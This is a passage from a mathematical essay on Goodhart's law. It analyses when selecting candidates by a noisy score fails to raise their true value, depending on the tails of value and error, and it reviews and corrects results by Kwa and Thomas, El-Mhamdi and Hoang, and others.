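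Cline and Hsing (2022), in *Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables*, prove that every subexponential distribution has some threshold, growing with m, beyond which the one-jump approximation holds. That general result doesn't locate the threshold. Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008), in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*, do so with a single theory for all subexponential distributions. For terms with mean 0 and variance 1, it comes down to two requirements on x:

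- Many small steps must be an unlikely way to reach x. As a rule of thumb, x has to be at least J, where J² ≈ −2m ln(m · T(J)). This is the comparison between the normal curve and the jump again.
- The tail must be insensitive to the fluctuations of the other terms. These are of size √m, so T(x − √m) has to be close to T(x).

For power-law tails, the small steps set the boundary, because the insensitivity requirement is met once x is many times √m.

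For stretched exponential tails, insensitivity requires x¹⁻ᵏ to be much larger than √m. For k = 1/2, x must therefore be much larger than m, so with a hundred terms the total would have to be many times 10 standard deviations above its mean. The rule of thumb for small steps gives a much lower boundary, of order m^(2/3). Between these two levels, a large total is already more likely to come from a single jump, but m · T(x) understates the probability of such a total, because ordinary fluctuations in the other terms can make the necessary jump smaller and substantially more likely. The lognormal distribution lies between the two cases. The total's excess over its mean must be much larger than √m · ln m, which is ln m standard deviations of the total, or 4.6 for a hundred terms.

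For tails that fall faster than e^(−√x), *Uniform Approximations for the M/G/1 Queue with Subexponential Processing Times* finds that waiting times in a queue may have an intermediate range where neither the usual approximation for a busy queue nor the one-jump approximation is valid.

At the other extreme, a tail index of exactly 2, the boundary formula wrongly gives zero. Berger and colleagues extend the theory to this case, including distributions whose variance is infinite but whose sums still approach a normal curve, such as the one with tail T(x) = x⁻² for x ≥ 1. For this tail, the scale of the fluctuations is about √(m ln m) instead of a multiple of √m, and their result puts the boundary at roughly √(2 ln ln m) times that scale. This factor barely grows, from about 1.7 for a hundred terms to 2.3 for a million. With an index below 2 there is no normal range, and every total far outside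 the usual scale of fluctuation comes from one jump.

### Errors made of many small faults

Suppose the foundation's reviewer fills in a checklist of a hundred items, and the error in the score is the sum of a hundred independent faults with the Pareto distribution above. Most of the errors then look roughly normal, and a reviewer who is a point or two too generous overall has usually been slightly generous on many items. But an error 5 standard deviations above the mean, about 43 points, occurs roughly once in 900 proposals, compared with once in 3.5 million under a normal distribution, and nearly all of it usually comes from a single item. Selecting the highest score favours errors in this range, which a test on a few dozen proposals would miss.

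Adding more parts doesn't make the tail lighter, because the total has the same tail index a as each part. Far enough into the tail, at a given number of standard deviations, combining m equal parts divides the probability of an extreme error by m^(a/2 − 1). For a = 3 and m = 100, that is a factor of only 10. At 10 standard deviations the reduction is smaller, from 1 in 1,049 for a single part to about 1 in 6,839 for a hundred.

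These results assume that every candidate has the same number of parts, but a long proposal offers more opportunities for error than a short one. *On Upper Bounds for the Tail Distribution of Geometric Sums* (Richards, 2008) gives an example with a random number of terms. The mean number is 5, and each further term is added with probability 0.8. The terms are Pareto with minimum 1 and index 5. In simulation, the sum exceeds 30 with probability 0.00547, while the one-jump approximation gives 0.0000002, which is more than 26,000 times too small. The sum usually gets that high by having many terms. At an average of 1.25 each, 24 terms are enough to reach 30, and the chance of at least 24 is 0.8²³, or about 0.006. One jump is the more likely explanation only for sums somewhere above 100.

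## What a high score reveals about a bounded value

Suppose first that value has an upper limit, as it does when a proposal either works or fails. Very high scores are then mostly error, but the tail of the error distribution determines whether the items with those scores have the highest possible value, no more than average value, or something in between.

### Two possible values

In the earlier example, value is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the error is Pareto with minimum 1 and tail index 3. A candidate worth 1 passes a threshold t if its error exceeds t − 1, and a candidate worth 0 passes if its error exceeds t. By Bayes' rule,

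Pr(V = 1 | U > t) = T(t − 1) / [T(t − 1) + T(t)].

Since value is 0 or 1, this probability is also the expected value. At t = 2, every candidate worth 1 passes, because its error always exceeds 1, and so does one in eight of the candidates worth 0. The expected value is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, and no rule that accepts the same 56% of candidates could do better. At t = 3, the two tail probabilities are 1/8 and 1/27, and the expected value is 0.77. From t = 2 upwards, the odds that a successful candidate is worth 1 are

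T(t − 1) / T(t) = (t / (t − 1))³,

which fall towards 1 as t grows. The expected value falls towards 0.5, the expected value of an unselected candidate.

The next table also includes the exponential and normal errors with the same variance of 0.75. Because the three errors have different means, each row uses thresholds that accept the same share of candidates.

| Share accepted | Threshold with Pareto error | Expected value, Pareto | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, normal |
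|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 8% | 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 85 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 843 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 985,000 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.998 |

With mild selection, the Pareto error gives the best results of the three. Seven in eight Pareto errors lie between 1 and 2, so most scores are enough to tell the two values apart, and much of the variance comes from rare large errors. Stricter selection picks out those rare errors. With exponential error, lowering the threshold by one point multiplies the tail probability by 3.17 wherever the threshold is, so the odds in favor of the higher value stay at 3.17 to 1 once the selector rejects at least a third of the candidates. With normal error, those odds keep growing as selection gets stricter.

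The Pareto result extends to any value between fixed limits. Bayes' rule then gives

E[V | U > t] = E[V · T(t − V)] / E[T(t − V)].

If the error is long-tailed, T(t − v)/T(t) tends to 1 for every possible value v. Dividing the numerator and denominator by T(t) shows that the expected value tends to E[V]. So when value is bounded and independent of error, every long-tailed error leads to catastrophic Goodhart, whether or not it is subexponential. A heavy tail alone is not enough. If the error is the prize in the St Petersburg game, whose tail probability halves at each power of two, the expected value in the 0-or-1 example keeps switching between 1/2 and 2/3 as t grows.

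### How much likelihood a unit of value saves

Now take a candidate with a score of exactly s. Either it is worth 1 and its error is s − 1, or it is worth 0 and its error is s. If f is the density of the error, the odds of the first explanation are f(s − 1)/f(s), so what matters is how fast f falls. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a study of how to choose among a language model's answers by score, measure this with the hazard slope, the rate at which the log density falls:

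ψ(x) = −(d/dx) ln f(x).

This is the slope of g, the negative log density whose curvature determined how two terms split a large sum. For a value of 0 or 1,

log-odds of value 1 given score s = original log-odds + ∫ ψ(x) dx, with x running from s − 1 to s.

At a given score, a candidate with one more unit of value has one unit less error. The hazard slope measures how much more likely the smaller error is, on a log scale.

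For the Pareto error, ψ(x) = 4/x. At a score of 10, the saving is about 0.42, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. At a score of 100, it is 0.04, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. For the exponential error, the saving is 1.155 at every score. For the normal error, ψ(x) = x/0.75, so a score of 3 raises the odds to 28 to 1 and a score of 5 raises them to 403 to 1.

When selection uses a threshold instead of an exact score, the hazard rate f(x)/T(x) replaces the hazard slope. For the Pareto error, the hazard rate is 3/x, compared with a hazard slope of 4/x. Gui and colleagues show that if the hazard slope has a limit, the hazard rate has the same limit, so both ways of selecting approach the same expected value as x grows.

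### Three possible limits

The main theorem of Gui and colleagues covers every bounded value. Let V lie between v_min and v_max, with some chance of values arbitrarily close to v_max, and let the error be independent of V. Suppose that ψ(x) tends to a limit λ as x grows, where λ may be zero or infinite. Then

E[V | U = s] → m(λ) as s → ∞, where m(λ) = E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

The function m gives the average value after weighting each candidate by e^(λV). It equals E[V] when λ is 0, rises with λ, and approaches v_max as λ goes to infinity. There are therefore three cases:

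- If λ is infinite, expected value tends to v_max. This happens with normal error and with any density proportional to e^(−|x|ᵏ) where k is above 1.
- If λ is positive and finite, expected value levels off between E[V] and v_max. Exponential, logistic and gamma errors do this, and so does the Laplace distribution, which is exponential on both sides.
- If λ is zero, expected value returns to E[V], which is catastrophic Goodhart. Pareto, Student-t, lognormal and stretched exponential errors all belong here.

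The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which weights each possible value v by f(s − v). Dividing this weight by f(s) gives the exponential of the integral of ψ from s − v to s. Because v is bounded, so is the length of this interval, and ψ is close to λ throughout it when s is large. If λ is finite, the integral tends to λv and the ratio to e^(λv), which gives m(λ).

If λ is infinite, then for any small δ > 0, candidates worth less than v_max − δ need at least δ/2 more error to reach a given score than candidates worth more than v_max − δ/2. Their likelihood is therefore lower by a factor of at least e^(ψδ/2), where ψ now stands for the smallest slope in the relevant region. This factor grows without limit as the score rises, so nearly all the probability ends up on values within δ of the maximum.

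Both parts rely on value being bounded, since an unbounded value could itself account for most of a very high score. The theorem assumes an error density that is positive everywhere, whereas a Pareto error with a minimum of 1 has zero density below 1. But the limit depends only on the far tail, so the result holds for this error too.

The fall to E[V] is slow. For a power-law tail with index a, T(t − v)/T(t) is about 1 + av/t when t is large, and substituting this into Bayes' rule gives

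E[V | U > t] ≈ E[V] + a · Var(V) / t.

In the 0-or-1 example, the formula gives 0.575 at t = 10, and the exact figure is 0.578. Doubling the threshold halves the remaining advantage and, for a = 3, cuts the number of accepted candidates to an eighth.

A few heavy-tailed errors are enough to change the limit. Gui and colleagues prove that if most errors come from a light-tailed distribution and the rest from a power-law one, expected value still returns to E[V], however rare the power-law errors are. Suppose the error is normal with variance 0.75 for 999 candidates in 1,000 and Pareto for the rest. Expected value first rises, as it would with purely normal error, and reaches 0.98 when 1 candidate in 680 passes. It has fallen to 0.69 when 1 in 78,000 passes, because most of the candidates that pass then have Pareto errors.

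### When a higher score lowers expected value

The limit doesn't describe what happens on the way to it. Suppose value has only two possible levels, low and high. As the score s rises, the log-odds of the high value change at the rate

ψ(s − low) − ψ(s − high).

The first term is the hazard slope at the larger error, which would produce the score if the value were low, and the second is the slope at the smaller error, which would produce it if the value were high. So a higher score lowers expected value exactly where the hazard slope is smaller at the larger error. If the slope falls anywhere as the error grows, then for some pair of values a higher score will lower expected value.

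A density whose hazard slope never falls is called log-concave, because the logarithm of the density then never curves upwards. Normal, exponential, Laplace, logistic and uniform densities are all log-concave. Gui and colleagues prove that log-concave error is exactly the condition under which a higher score never lowers expected value, whatever the distribution of a bounded value. The two-value case shows that the condition is necessary. To show that it is sufficient, they derive the identity

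rate of change of E[V | U = s] = −Cov(V, ψ(s − V) | U = s).

If ψ never falls, then ψ(s − V) never rises as V increases, so the covariance is zero or negative and the rate of change is zero or positive. For normal error with variance σ², the rate is Var(V | U = s)/σ², so the expected value rises with the score as long as V remains uncertain given the score.

With Student-t error, expected value rises and then falls as the score increases. For example, when the error has 3 degrees of freedom and a variance of 0.75, the hazard slope rises until the error reaches 0.87 and then falls. If the value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, expected value peaks at 0.90 when the score is 1.5, then drops to 0.81 at a score of 3 and 0.60 at a score of 10.

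Gui and colleagues treat a falling hazard slope as a sign of heavy tails, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a reviewer makes normal errors, with standard deviation 0.5 on the nine proposals in ten she reviews carefully and 3 on the tenth, which she reviews carelessly. Every error is light-tailed, so an extreme enough score almost certainly means a value of 1. But the expected value falls from 0.96 at a score of 1.5 to 0.57 at a score of 3, and is still only 0.74 at a score of 10. A score of 3 nearly always comes from careless reviewing, where an error of 3 is nearly as likely as an error of 2. A selector can therefore lose most of the benefit of selection at realistic scores even if the tail is light.

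Bradley Efron proved a related theorem in 1965, and *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) reviews it and gives a new proof. It applies to two independent, log-concave quantities and any function that never decreases as either quantity rises. The function's expectation given the sum of the two quantities then never decreases as that sum rises. Taking the function to be value, and then error, shows that neither expected value nor expected error falls as the score rises. Gui and colleagues need only the error to be log-concave, but their conclusion concerns only value. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) gives examples of pairs that have Efron's property but are neither log-concave nor independent.

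### Outliers in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians came to the heavy-tailed case through a different problem. They have a prior distribution for an unknown quantity, receive an observation far from where the prior led them to expect it, and must decide how far this outlier should move their estimate. According to Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, Bruno de Finetti first described the problem in 1961, and Dennis Lindley suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make estimates less sensitive to outliers. In 1973, Philip Dawid found conditions under which an outlier's influence disappears completely as the outlier moves further away. In 1979, Anthony O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to check.

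The third case of the theorem applies if we take the unknown quantity to be a candidate's value and the observation to be its score. An extreme score then carries no information about value, and the best estimate returns to the prior estimate. This helps a statistician because one faulty measurement can't ruin the estimate, but a selector who takes only the highest scores is relying on observations the statistician would ignore.

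Andrade and O'Hagan also explain why knowing that the variances were equal helped so little in the table above. Variance normally determines how much weight a source of information deserves, but when two sources conflict, the weight depends on their tails. A score of 10 for a candidate worth at most 1 is such a conflict. Their results concern an unknown quantity that multiplies the error instead of being added to it. In that case, even an infinitely distant observation keeps some influence.

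This theory covers fairly simple models. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs for models with one or several unknowns but say these proofs don't begin to address the complexity of models in routine use.

### Correlation among the candidates that pass

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and value among candidates above a threshold. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative.

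Their first theorem takes a value that is uniform between 0 and 1 and an exponential error with rate λ. At every threshold above 1, the correlation is exactly zero and the expected value is

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ,

which is m(λ) for a uniform value. With λ = 10, so that the average error is 0.1, the top 10% of candidates have an expected value of 0.90, and a higher threshold doesn't improve it. The reason is that an exponential error has no memory. Once a candidate has passed, the amount by which it exceeds the threshold has the same distribution whatever its value, so the score no longer separates good candidates from bad ones.

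In the second theorem, value and error are both normal, so value has no upper limit. As the accepted share α shrinks, the correlation again tends to zero, but very slowly, roughly like 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of value. If the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.19 in the top millionth. Expected value keeps rising as α shrinks. The correlation falls mainly because the accepted candidates' scores are so close together, so a low correlation among them doesn't mean that selection has failed.

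In the third theorem, value is uniform and the error has a power-law tail with finite variance. Once the threshold is high enough, the correlation is negative, and it approaches zero from below as the threshold rises further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this by how far power-law errors overshoot. If a Pareto error with index a exceeds x, it does so by x/(a − 1) on average, so errors that have to be larger also overshoot by more. A candidate worth v needs an error above t − v to pass, and its average score, given that it passes, is

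t + (t − v)/(a − 1).

This is lower for more valuable candidates. They can pass with smaller errors, and smaller errors overshoot by less.

In the 0-or-1 example, at any threshold of 2 or more, the accepted candidates worth 1 score half a point less on average than the accepted candidates worth 0. The correlation between value and score is 0.5 among all candidates, −0.16 among those above 2, −0.11 among those above 3 and −0.03 among those above 10. Yet the candidates above 2 have an expected value of 0.89, the highest for any threshold. The negative correlation indicates little about how good the accepted candidates are, but it is a reason not to raise the threshold further. For example, a candidate that scores exactly 3 is worth 1 with probability 0.84, compared with 0.77 for all candidates above 3, so raising the threshold from 3 discards candidates that are better on average than those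 it keeps.

The fourth theorem shows that the correlation can be strongly negative even when errors are tiny. If the threshold is the maximum value plus the minimum error, then as the size of the errors shrinks to zero, the correlation tends to −1/(a − 1) for a above 3 and to −√((a − 2)/(2(a − 1))) for a between 2 and 3. These limits are most negative near a = 3, where they approach −1/2.

Suppose, for example, that value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is Pareto with index 3 and a minimum of 0.01. The correlation between score and value is above 0.999 among all candidates. The theorem's threshold is 1.01, which 1 candidate in 200 passes, and among those candidates the correlation is −0.40. Their expected value is 0.99. Raising the threshold lowers it to 0.92 when 1 candidate in 20,000 passes and to 0.67 when 1 in 2.7 million does. So within the selected group, higher scores go with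 lower values long before selection loses most of its benefit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb, based on the power-law case, that accepting a share of candidates smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation among all candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about half of the candidates. The rule is too crude to rely on. In the case just described, the threshold is 3%, but expected value peaks when the share is about 1%. In the 0-or-1 example, where the correlation is 0.5, the threshold is above 100%, which would rule out any selection, yet accepting the top 56% raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.89.

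They also tried lognormal error with a uniform value but could not analyse it mathematically. Their numerical calculations suggested that expected value rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Any second rise can't last, because the hazard slope of a lognormal density tends to zero, so expected value must eventually return to 0.5. With their parameters, the slope rises until the error is about 2.6 and then falls. Expected value therefore can't fall as the score rises towards 2.6 and can't rise once the score is above 3.6, so the second rise is probably a numerical artefact.

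## When value has a long tail of its own

A bounded value can't produce an extreme score without a large error. But many things people select for have no obvious upper limit. If the best research proposal is worth a hundred ordinary ones, an extreme score could come from an exceptional proposal with a typical error, or from a very large error in scoring an ordinary proposal.

### Odds set by two tails

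Write T_V for the tail function of value and T_X for that of error. When both are heavy-tailed, the cut-off argument for two terms with the same distribution carries over with little change. A score above a high threshold t almost always contains one large term and one ordinary one, so

Pr(U > t) ≈ T_V(t) + T_X(t),

and the odds that the large term is value are close to T_V(t)/T_X(t). This holds for power laws and for most other pairs of subexponential distributions in common use.

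Let value have tail index b and error have tail index a. The term with the smaller index has the heavier tail, and the odds that it is the large term in a high score grow without limit as the score rises, so it accounts for nearly every extreme score. If a = b, the odds of value to error approach a constant that depends on their scales. Suppose both are Pareto with index 3, with minimum 1 for value and 2 for error. Doubling the scale of the error multiplies its tail probability by 2³, so the odds are 1 to 8, and value is the large term in one extreme score out of nine. The expected value of a candidate with a high score s is then about s/9. If value and error were instead normal with mean 0, and error had twice the standard deviation of value, it would be s/5.

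When value and error have the same distribution, the expected value at a given score is exactly half that score, whatever the distribution, because swapping the two changes nothing. With normal tails, nearly every high score is about half value and half error, but Kwa and Thomas point out that with heavy tails, a high score is almost entirely one or the other, with equal probability.

For tails that are lighter than power laws, a difference in scale can be decisive. If value has the stretched exponential tail e^(−√t), and error has the same tail stretched to twice the scale, the odds in favour of value are

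e^(−√t) / e^(−√(t/2)) = e^(−0.29√t),

which tends to zero. Kwa and Thomas give an example of this kind, in which value reaches only half as far as error at the same level of rarity. In the limit, selecting on the score then does nothing for expected value.

### When expected value returns to average

The odds alone don't determine the expected value, because a rare success can be large enough to raise the average. Kwa and Thomas found a condition that rules this out. They proved the theorem in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up from 2023, and it appears again in the work of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose that:

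- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p above 1, tᵖ · T_V(t) / T_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U > t] → E[V], which is catastrophic Goodhart.

The third condition requires value's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. It holds for every p when value is normal or exponential and the error is lognormal or Pareto, or when value is lognormal and the error is Pareto. p matters mainly when both tails belong to the same family.

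As with a bounded value, the proof applies Bayes' rule and divides by T_X(t). Each possible value v then has a weight

Q(v) = T_X(t − v) / T_X(t),

and, with f_V as the density of value, the expected value is

E[V | U > t] = ∫ v f_V(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ f_V(v) Q(v) dv.

If Q were 1 everywhere, this would be E[V]. Kwa and Thomas therefore show that the numerator tends to E[V] and the denominator to 1. They split the possible values into four regions using the slowly growing cut-off h from the single-big-jump argument, chosen so that shifting t by h barely changes T_X(t).

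1. **v at most −h.** These candidates need an error even larger than t, so their weight is below 1. They contribute little even to the unselected mean, because that mean is finite and h grows without limit.
2. **v between −h and h.** Here Q is close to 1 throughout, because the error's tail is nearly flat over such a short distance. This region contains almost all unselected candidates, and its contribution tends to E[V].
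3. **v between h and t − h.** Value and error must both be moderately large. Subexponentiality makes this combination rare compared with a single jump in the error.
4. **v above t − h.** Value supplies the jump. These candidates may have enormous values, so their probability has to be small enough to compensate.

The last two regions need a bound on how much large values contribute to the mean. Let W(z) be the part of E[V] that comes from values above z:

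W(z) = ∫ v f_V(v) dv over v > z = z · T_V(z) + ∫ T_V(y) dy over y > z.

The third condition implies that W(z)/T_X(z) tends to zero. In the fourth region, Q is at most 1/T_X(t), so that region contributes at most W(t − h)/T_X(t). This bound tends to zero because T_X(t − h) is close to T_X(t).

For the third region, the 2024 version of the proof replaces v by its upper bound t, and then needs t · T_V(z)/T_X(z) to stay bounded for every z above h. That doesn't follow from the assumptions, because h can be far smaller than t. The theorem is still true, and keeping v inside the integral closes the gap. If X′ is a second, independent copy of the error, the contribution of the third region is at most

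(the largest value of W(z)/T_X(z) for z > h) × Pr(X > h, X′ > h, X + X′ > t) / T_X(t).

The first factor tends to zero by the third condition, and the second by subexponentiality.

The first two regions together contribute an amount to the denominator that tends to 1. Once h exceeds 1, the other two contribute less to the denominator than to the numerator, where their contribution tends to 0, so the whole denominator tends to 1.

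Kwa and colleagues also simulated selection with independent value and error. They gave value a standard deviation of 2 and error a standard deviation of 1, drew up to 65,536 candidates, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this 100 times. Value was either normal or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom. With normal error, the winner's value kept rising as they drew more candidates. They also paired each kind of value with lognormal error and with Student-t error with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. In five of these six combinations, the winner's value began to fall between 100 and 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, where value had 10 degrees of freedom and error had 5, it peaked only near the largest number tried. The theorem applies to all six except lognormal error with Student-t value, but it gives little idea of when the decline begins. In that exception, value has the heavier tail,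 because a lognormal tail falls faster than any power law, so the winner's value must eventually rise again. When the error had a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 1/2, selection hardly raised value.

### Rare successes that hold up the average

For power laws, the odds that value supplied the jump are proportional to t^(a − b). When it did, the value is around t or larger, so these successes add an amount proportional to

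t × t^(a − b) = t^(1 − (b − a))

to the expected value. This vanishes only if the gap b − a exceeds 1, which is why p must exceed 1 in the theorem.

| Value's index minus error's | Usual source of an extreme score | Expected value as t grows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | value | grows in proportion to t |
| 0 | either, with fixed odds | grows in proportion to t |
| Between 0 and 1 | error | grows like t^(1 − gap) |
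| Exactly 1 | error | levels off above E[V] |
| Above 1 | error | returns to E[V] |

When the gap is exactly 1, successes become rarer at the same rate as they become larger. If both distributions are Pareto with minimum 1, the expected value levels off at twice the unselected mean.

If value has tail index 3.5 and error has tail index 3, both with minimum 1, the odds that value supplied the jump are about 1 to √t. That is 1 to 10 at a threshold of 100 and 1 to 100 at a threshold of 10,000, so nearly every extreme score is due to error. But when value did supply the jump, it averages about 1.4t, so the mean value of all candidates that pass is about 1.4√t.

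| Threshold | Share accepted | Chance that value exceeds half the threshold | Median value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | – | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 455 | 27% | 1.49 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 1 in 870,000 | 9% | 1.26 | 13.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 965 million | 3% | 1.23 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 990 billion | 1% | 1.22 | 140 |

As the threshold rises, the median value of the selected candidates returns to that of unselected ones, while their mean value grows without limit. Someone who sees only a few selected candidates would probably conclude that selection had failed. Among 20 candidates that pass a threshold of 1,000, there is about a 54% chance that none passed because of high value. Yet the expected total value of 20 candidates that pass this threshold is about 890, compared with 28 for 20 unselected ones.

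Whether to raise the threshold then depends on what the selector needs. A foundation that funds many projects and cares about their total value should prefer the higher threshold if it can find enough candidates. A patient who needs one treatment that works gains almost nothing from the higher mean value and does better at a threshold of 10 than at 10,000.

Raising value's index to 5 makes the gap 2, and the theorem applies. Expected value is then 1.44 at a threshold of 10 and 1.27 at a threshold of 100, close to the unselected mean of 1.25.

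When value has the heavier tail, the same results hold with the roles of value and error exchanged. If value has tail index 3 and error has tail index 3.5, large values account for about 91% of scores above 100, but the average error among all scores above 100 is still 13.9. As the threshold t rises, the expected error returns to its ordinary mean only if value's tail is heavier than error's by more than a factor of t.

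The same boundary can appear when the tails are not power laws. Suppose value and error are both lognormal with the same σ, and the error has twice the scale. The ratio of value's tail to error's tail is roughly proportional to t^(−ln 2/σ²). With σ = 1, the exponent is −0.69, so expected value grows like t^0.31. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −2.8, and expected value returns to average.

### Errors lighter than exponential

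The converse theorem requires much less of value. Suppose that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and

T_X(t + 1) / T_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U > t] → ∞. Normal errors and all bounded errors meet this condition. With bounded errors, once t passes the maximum error, the score can exceed t only if value makes up the difference. Value may be light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

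For the proof, choose any level c and compare candidates worth less than c with candidates worth more than c + 1. A candidate in the lower group needs an error above t − c to pass. One in the upper group passes with any error above t − c − 1. The odds of the lower group against the upper, given a score above t, are therefore at most

[T_X(t − c) / T_X(t − c − 1)] × [Pr(V < c) / Pr(V > c + 1)].

The second factor is fixed and the first tends to zero, so the share of selected candidates worth less than c tends to zero. Extremely negative values among them can't keep the mean low, because selecting on the score also raises the average value of candidates below c. Since c can be as high as we like, both the mean and the median grow without limit. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that any fixed distance can replace the 1 in the condition, and that the limit may not exist if the error's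 tail falls in large jumps.

An exponential error falls just outside the theorem, because its tail ratio is constant. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and the value is standard normal, expected value levels off at 1, even though value has no upper limit. In a table of the independent cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) class all pairs of light tails as "benign", meaning that expected value reaches its maximum even though the correlation between value and score disappears. This is true of two normal distributions but not of the exponential example. For two heavy tails, they say in the table only that the outcome depends on the relative shape of the tails.

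### Correlation with two power laws

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the same pair of power laws through the correlation between value and score among accepted candidates. They describe each distribution by the exponent of its density, which is one more than its tail index. They assume density exponents above 3, so both tail indices are above 2 and both variances are finite. In terms of tail indices, their theorem has three cases as the accepted share α shrinks:

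- If value has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1.
- If value's index exceeds the error's by an amount d between 0 and 2, the correlation tends to zero in proportion to α^(d/2a), and they give its sign as negative.
- If the gap is above 2, the correlation is negative and tends to zero in proportion to α^(1/a).

The sign in the second case is correct only for gaps above 1. Their formula contains a constant that they state is positive, but they prove this only for gaps above 1. For smaller gaps the constant is negative, which makes the correlation positive. With indices of 3.5 and 3, for example, the formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.06 among candidates above 100.

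Among the candidates whose value jumped, a higher score means a higher value, which raises the correlation. But an error that jumps overshoots the threshold by t/(a − 1) on average, while a value that jumps overshoots it by only t/(b − 1). Candidates of ordinary value therefore tend to score slightly higher than those whose value jumped, which lowers the correlation. The two effects balance when the gap is 1, which is also where expected value stops growing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's intermediate formulas also show expected value growing like t^(1 − d) for gaps d between 0 and 1, so their conclusion that optimising the score would be "greatly counter-productive" doesn't apply in that range.

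In their illustration, value has index 6 and error index 2.5, and the harmful effect appears only when about 1 candidate in 4 million passes. They meant the error to have 1/256 of value's standard deviation, but their printed scaling formula is inverted, and the 1-in-4-million figure matches an error 37 times larger than intended. With the intended error, the jump would be equally likely to come from value or error only when about 1 candidate in 24 trillion passes.

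The level at which the tails cross can therefore matter more than which tail is heavier in the limit. Suppose value has index 3.5 and minimum 1, while error has index 3 and minimum 0.1. The error has the heavier tail, but T_V and T_X are equal only at t = 1,000,000, which roughly one candidate in 5 × 10²⁰ would reach. Value accounts for most of the high scores at every threshold a selector could use in practice.

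### Results too good to be true

Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), which Kwa and Thomas recommend as background to their own, uses the example of a government that tests 2,000 health interventions. The true effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each trial adds a normally distributed error. The best estimate of an intervention's true effect is half the measured effect if the error's standard deviation is also 1, and a tenth if it is 3.

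Neyman then supposes that half the trials are of each kind, but that the reader can't tell which are which. As the measured result increases, the expected effect rises to about 0.64 at a result of 2.5, falls to about 0.52 at 4.5, and then rises again. Expected value followed the same pattern with the careful and careless reviewing of proposals.

In the essay's final model, the standard deviation of the error varies continuously between trials, and its logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.7. The expected effect now peaks at 0.57, when the measured result is about 2.8, and falls for larger results. An effect of 0.57 is at about the 72nd percentile of interventions, so no result would lead the reader to expect an effect in the top quarter.

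Each trial's error is normal, but for a reader who doesn't know its standard deviation, the error is heavy-tailed, because the product of a normal variable and a lognormal variable is heavy-tailed. The true effect is normal, so Kwa and Thomas's theorem applies, and the expected effect eventually returns to zero.

The conclusion depends on true effects being normally distributed. One commenter on the essay objected that the best interventions are far better than average, and that a normal error would hardly affect the estimate for an intervention 10 standard deviations above the mean. Neyman replied that the uncertainty about the size of the error might also follow a power law, for instance if larger effects are harder to measure. If true effects and errors both follow power laws, the outcome depends on their indices and scales, as above.

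Another reader, commenting on a second posting of *How much do you believe your results?*, cited work on more than 20,000 effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials. A Cauchy distribution fitted the true effects well when each was divided by its standard error. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, the expected effect given a large result s is then about s − 2/s, or 9.8 for a result of 10, so large results would need almost no correction. But the standard error measures only sampling error. The calculation leaves out bad trial design and data mistakes, which could produce a result of 10 much more often than a normal error would.

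### Not knowing which tail is heavier

Scores alone are not enough to determine whether value or error has the heavier tail, because exchanging the distributions of V and X leaves the distribution of U unchanged. If both have power-law tails, the score's tail index is the smaller of the two, whichever variable it comes from. However, if value and error are independent, a light-tailed score implies that neither has a heavy upper tail.

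Suppose a selector thinks it equally likely that value has index 3 and error index 5, or the reverse, both with minimum 1. By symmetry, a candidate with score s has an expected value of s/2, so a higher score still means higher value on average. But choosing several winners spreads the risk less than it would if the indices were equal. With equal indices and scales, about five out of ten extreme winners would be real successes. Here, either nearly all winners above a threshold of 100 would be real successes, or nearly none would. Checking the true value of one extreme winner would almost settle which case holds, so it makes sense to do that before committing to the rest.

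Kwa and Thomas are more cautious when the selector can influence the errors. They consider a heavy-tailed error dangerous if value is light-tailed, but acceptable if value is also heavy-tailed and the error's tail is not much heavier. Since the selector may not know which case applies, they recommend making the error light-tailed. The converse theorem supports this advice if value is unbounded and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

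Independence between error and value also ensures that the selected candidates are never worse on average than candidates picked at random. For any fixed error x, a candidate passes only if its value exceeds t − x, and removing the lowest values can't reduce the average. Averaging over the errors of the candidates that pass gives E[V | U > t] ≥ E[V] at every threshold, whatever the tails. Raising the threshold can still lose the gain made at a lower one.

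## Choosing the best of N candidates

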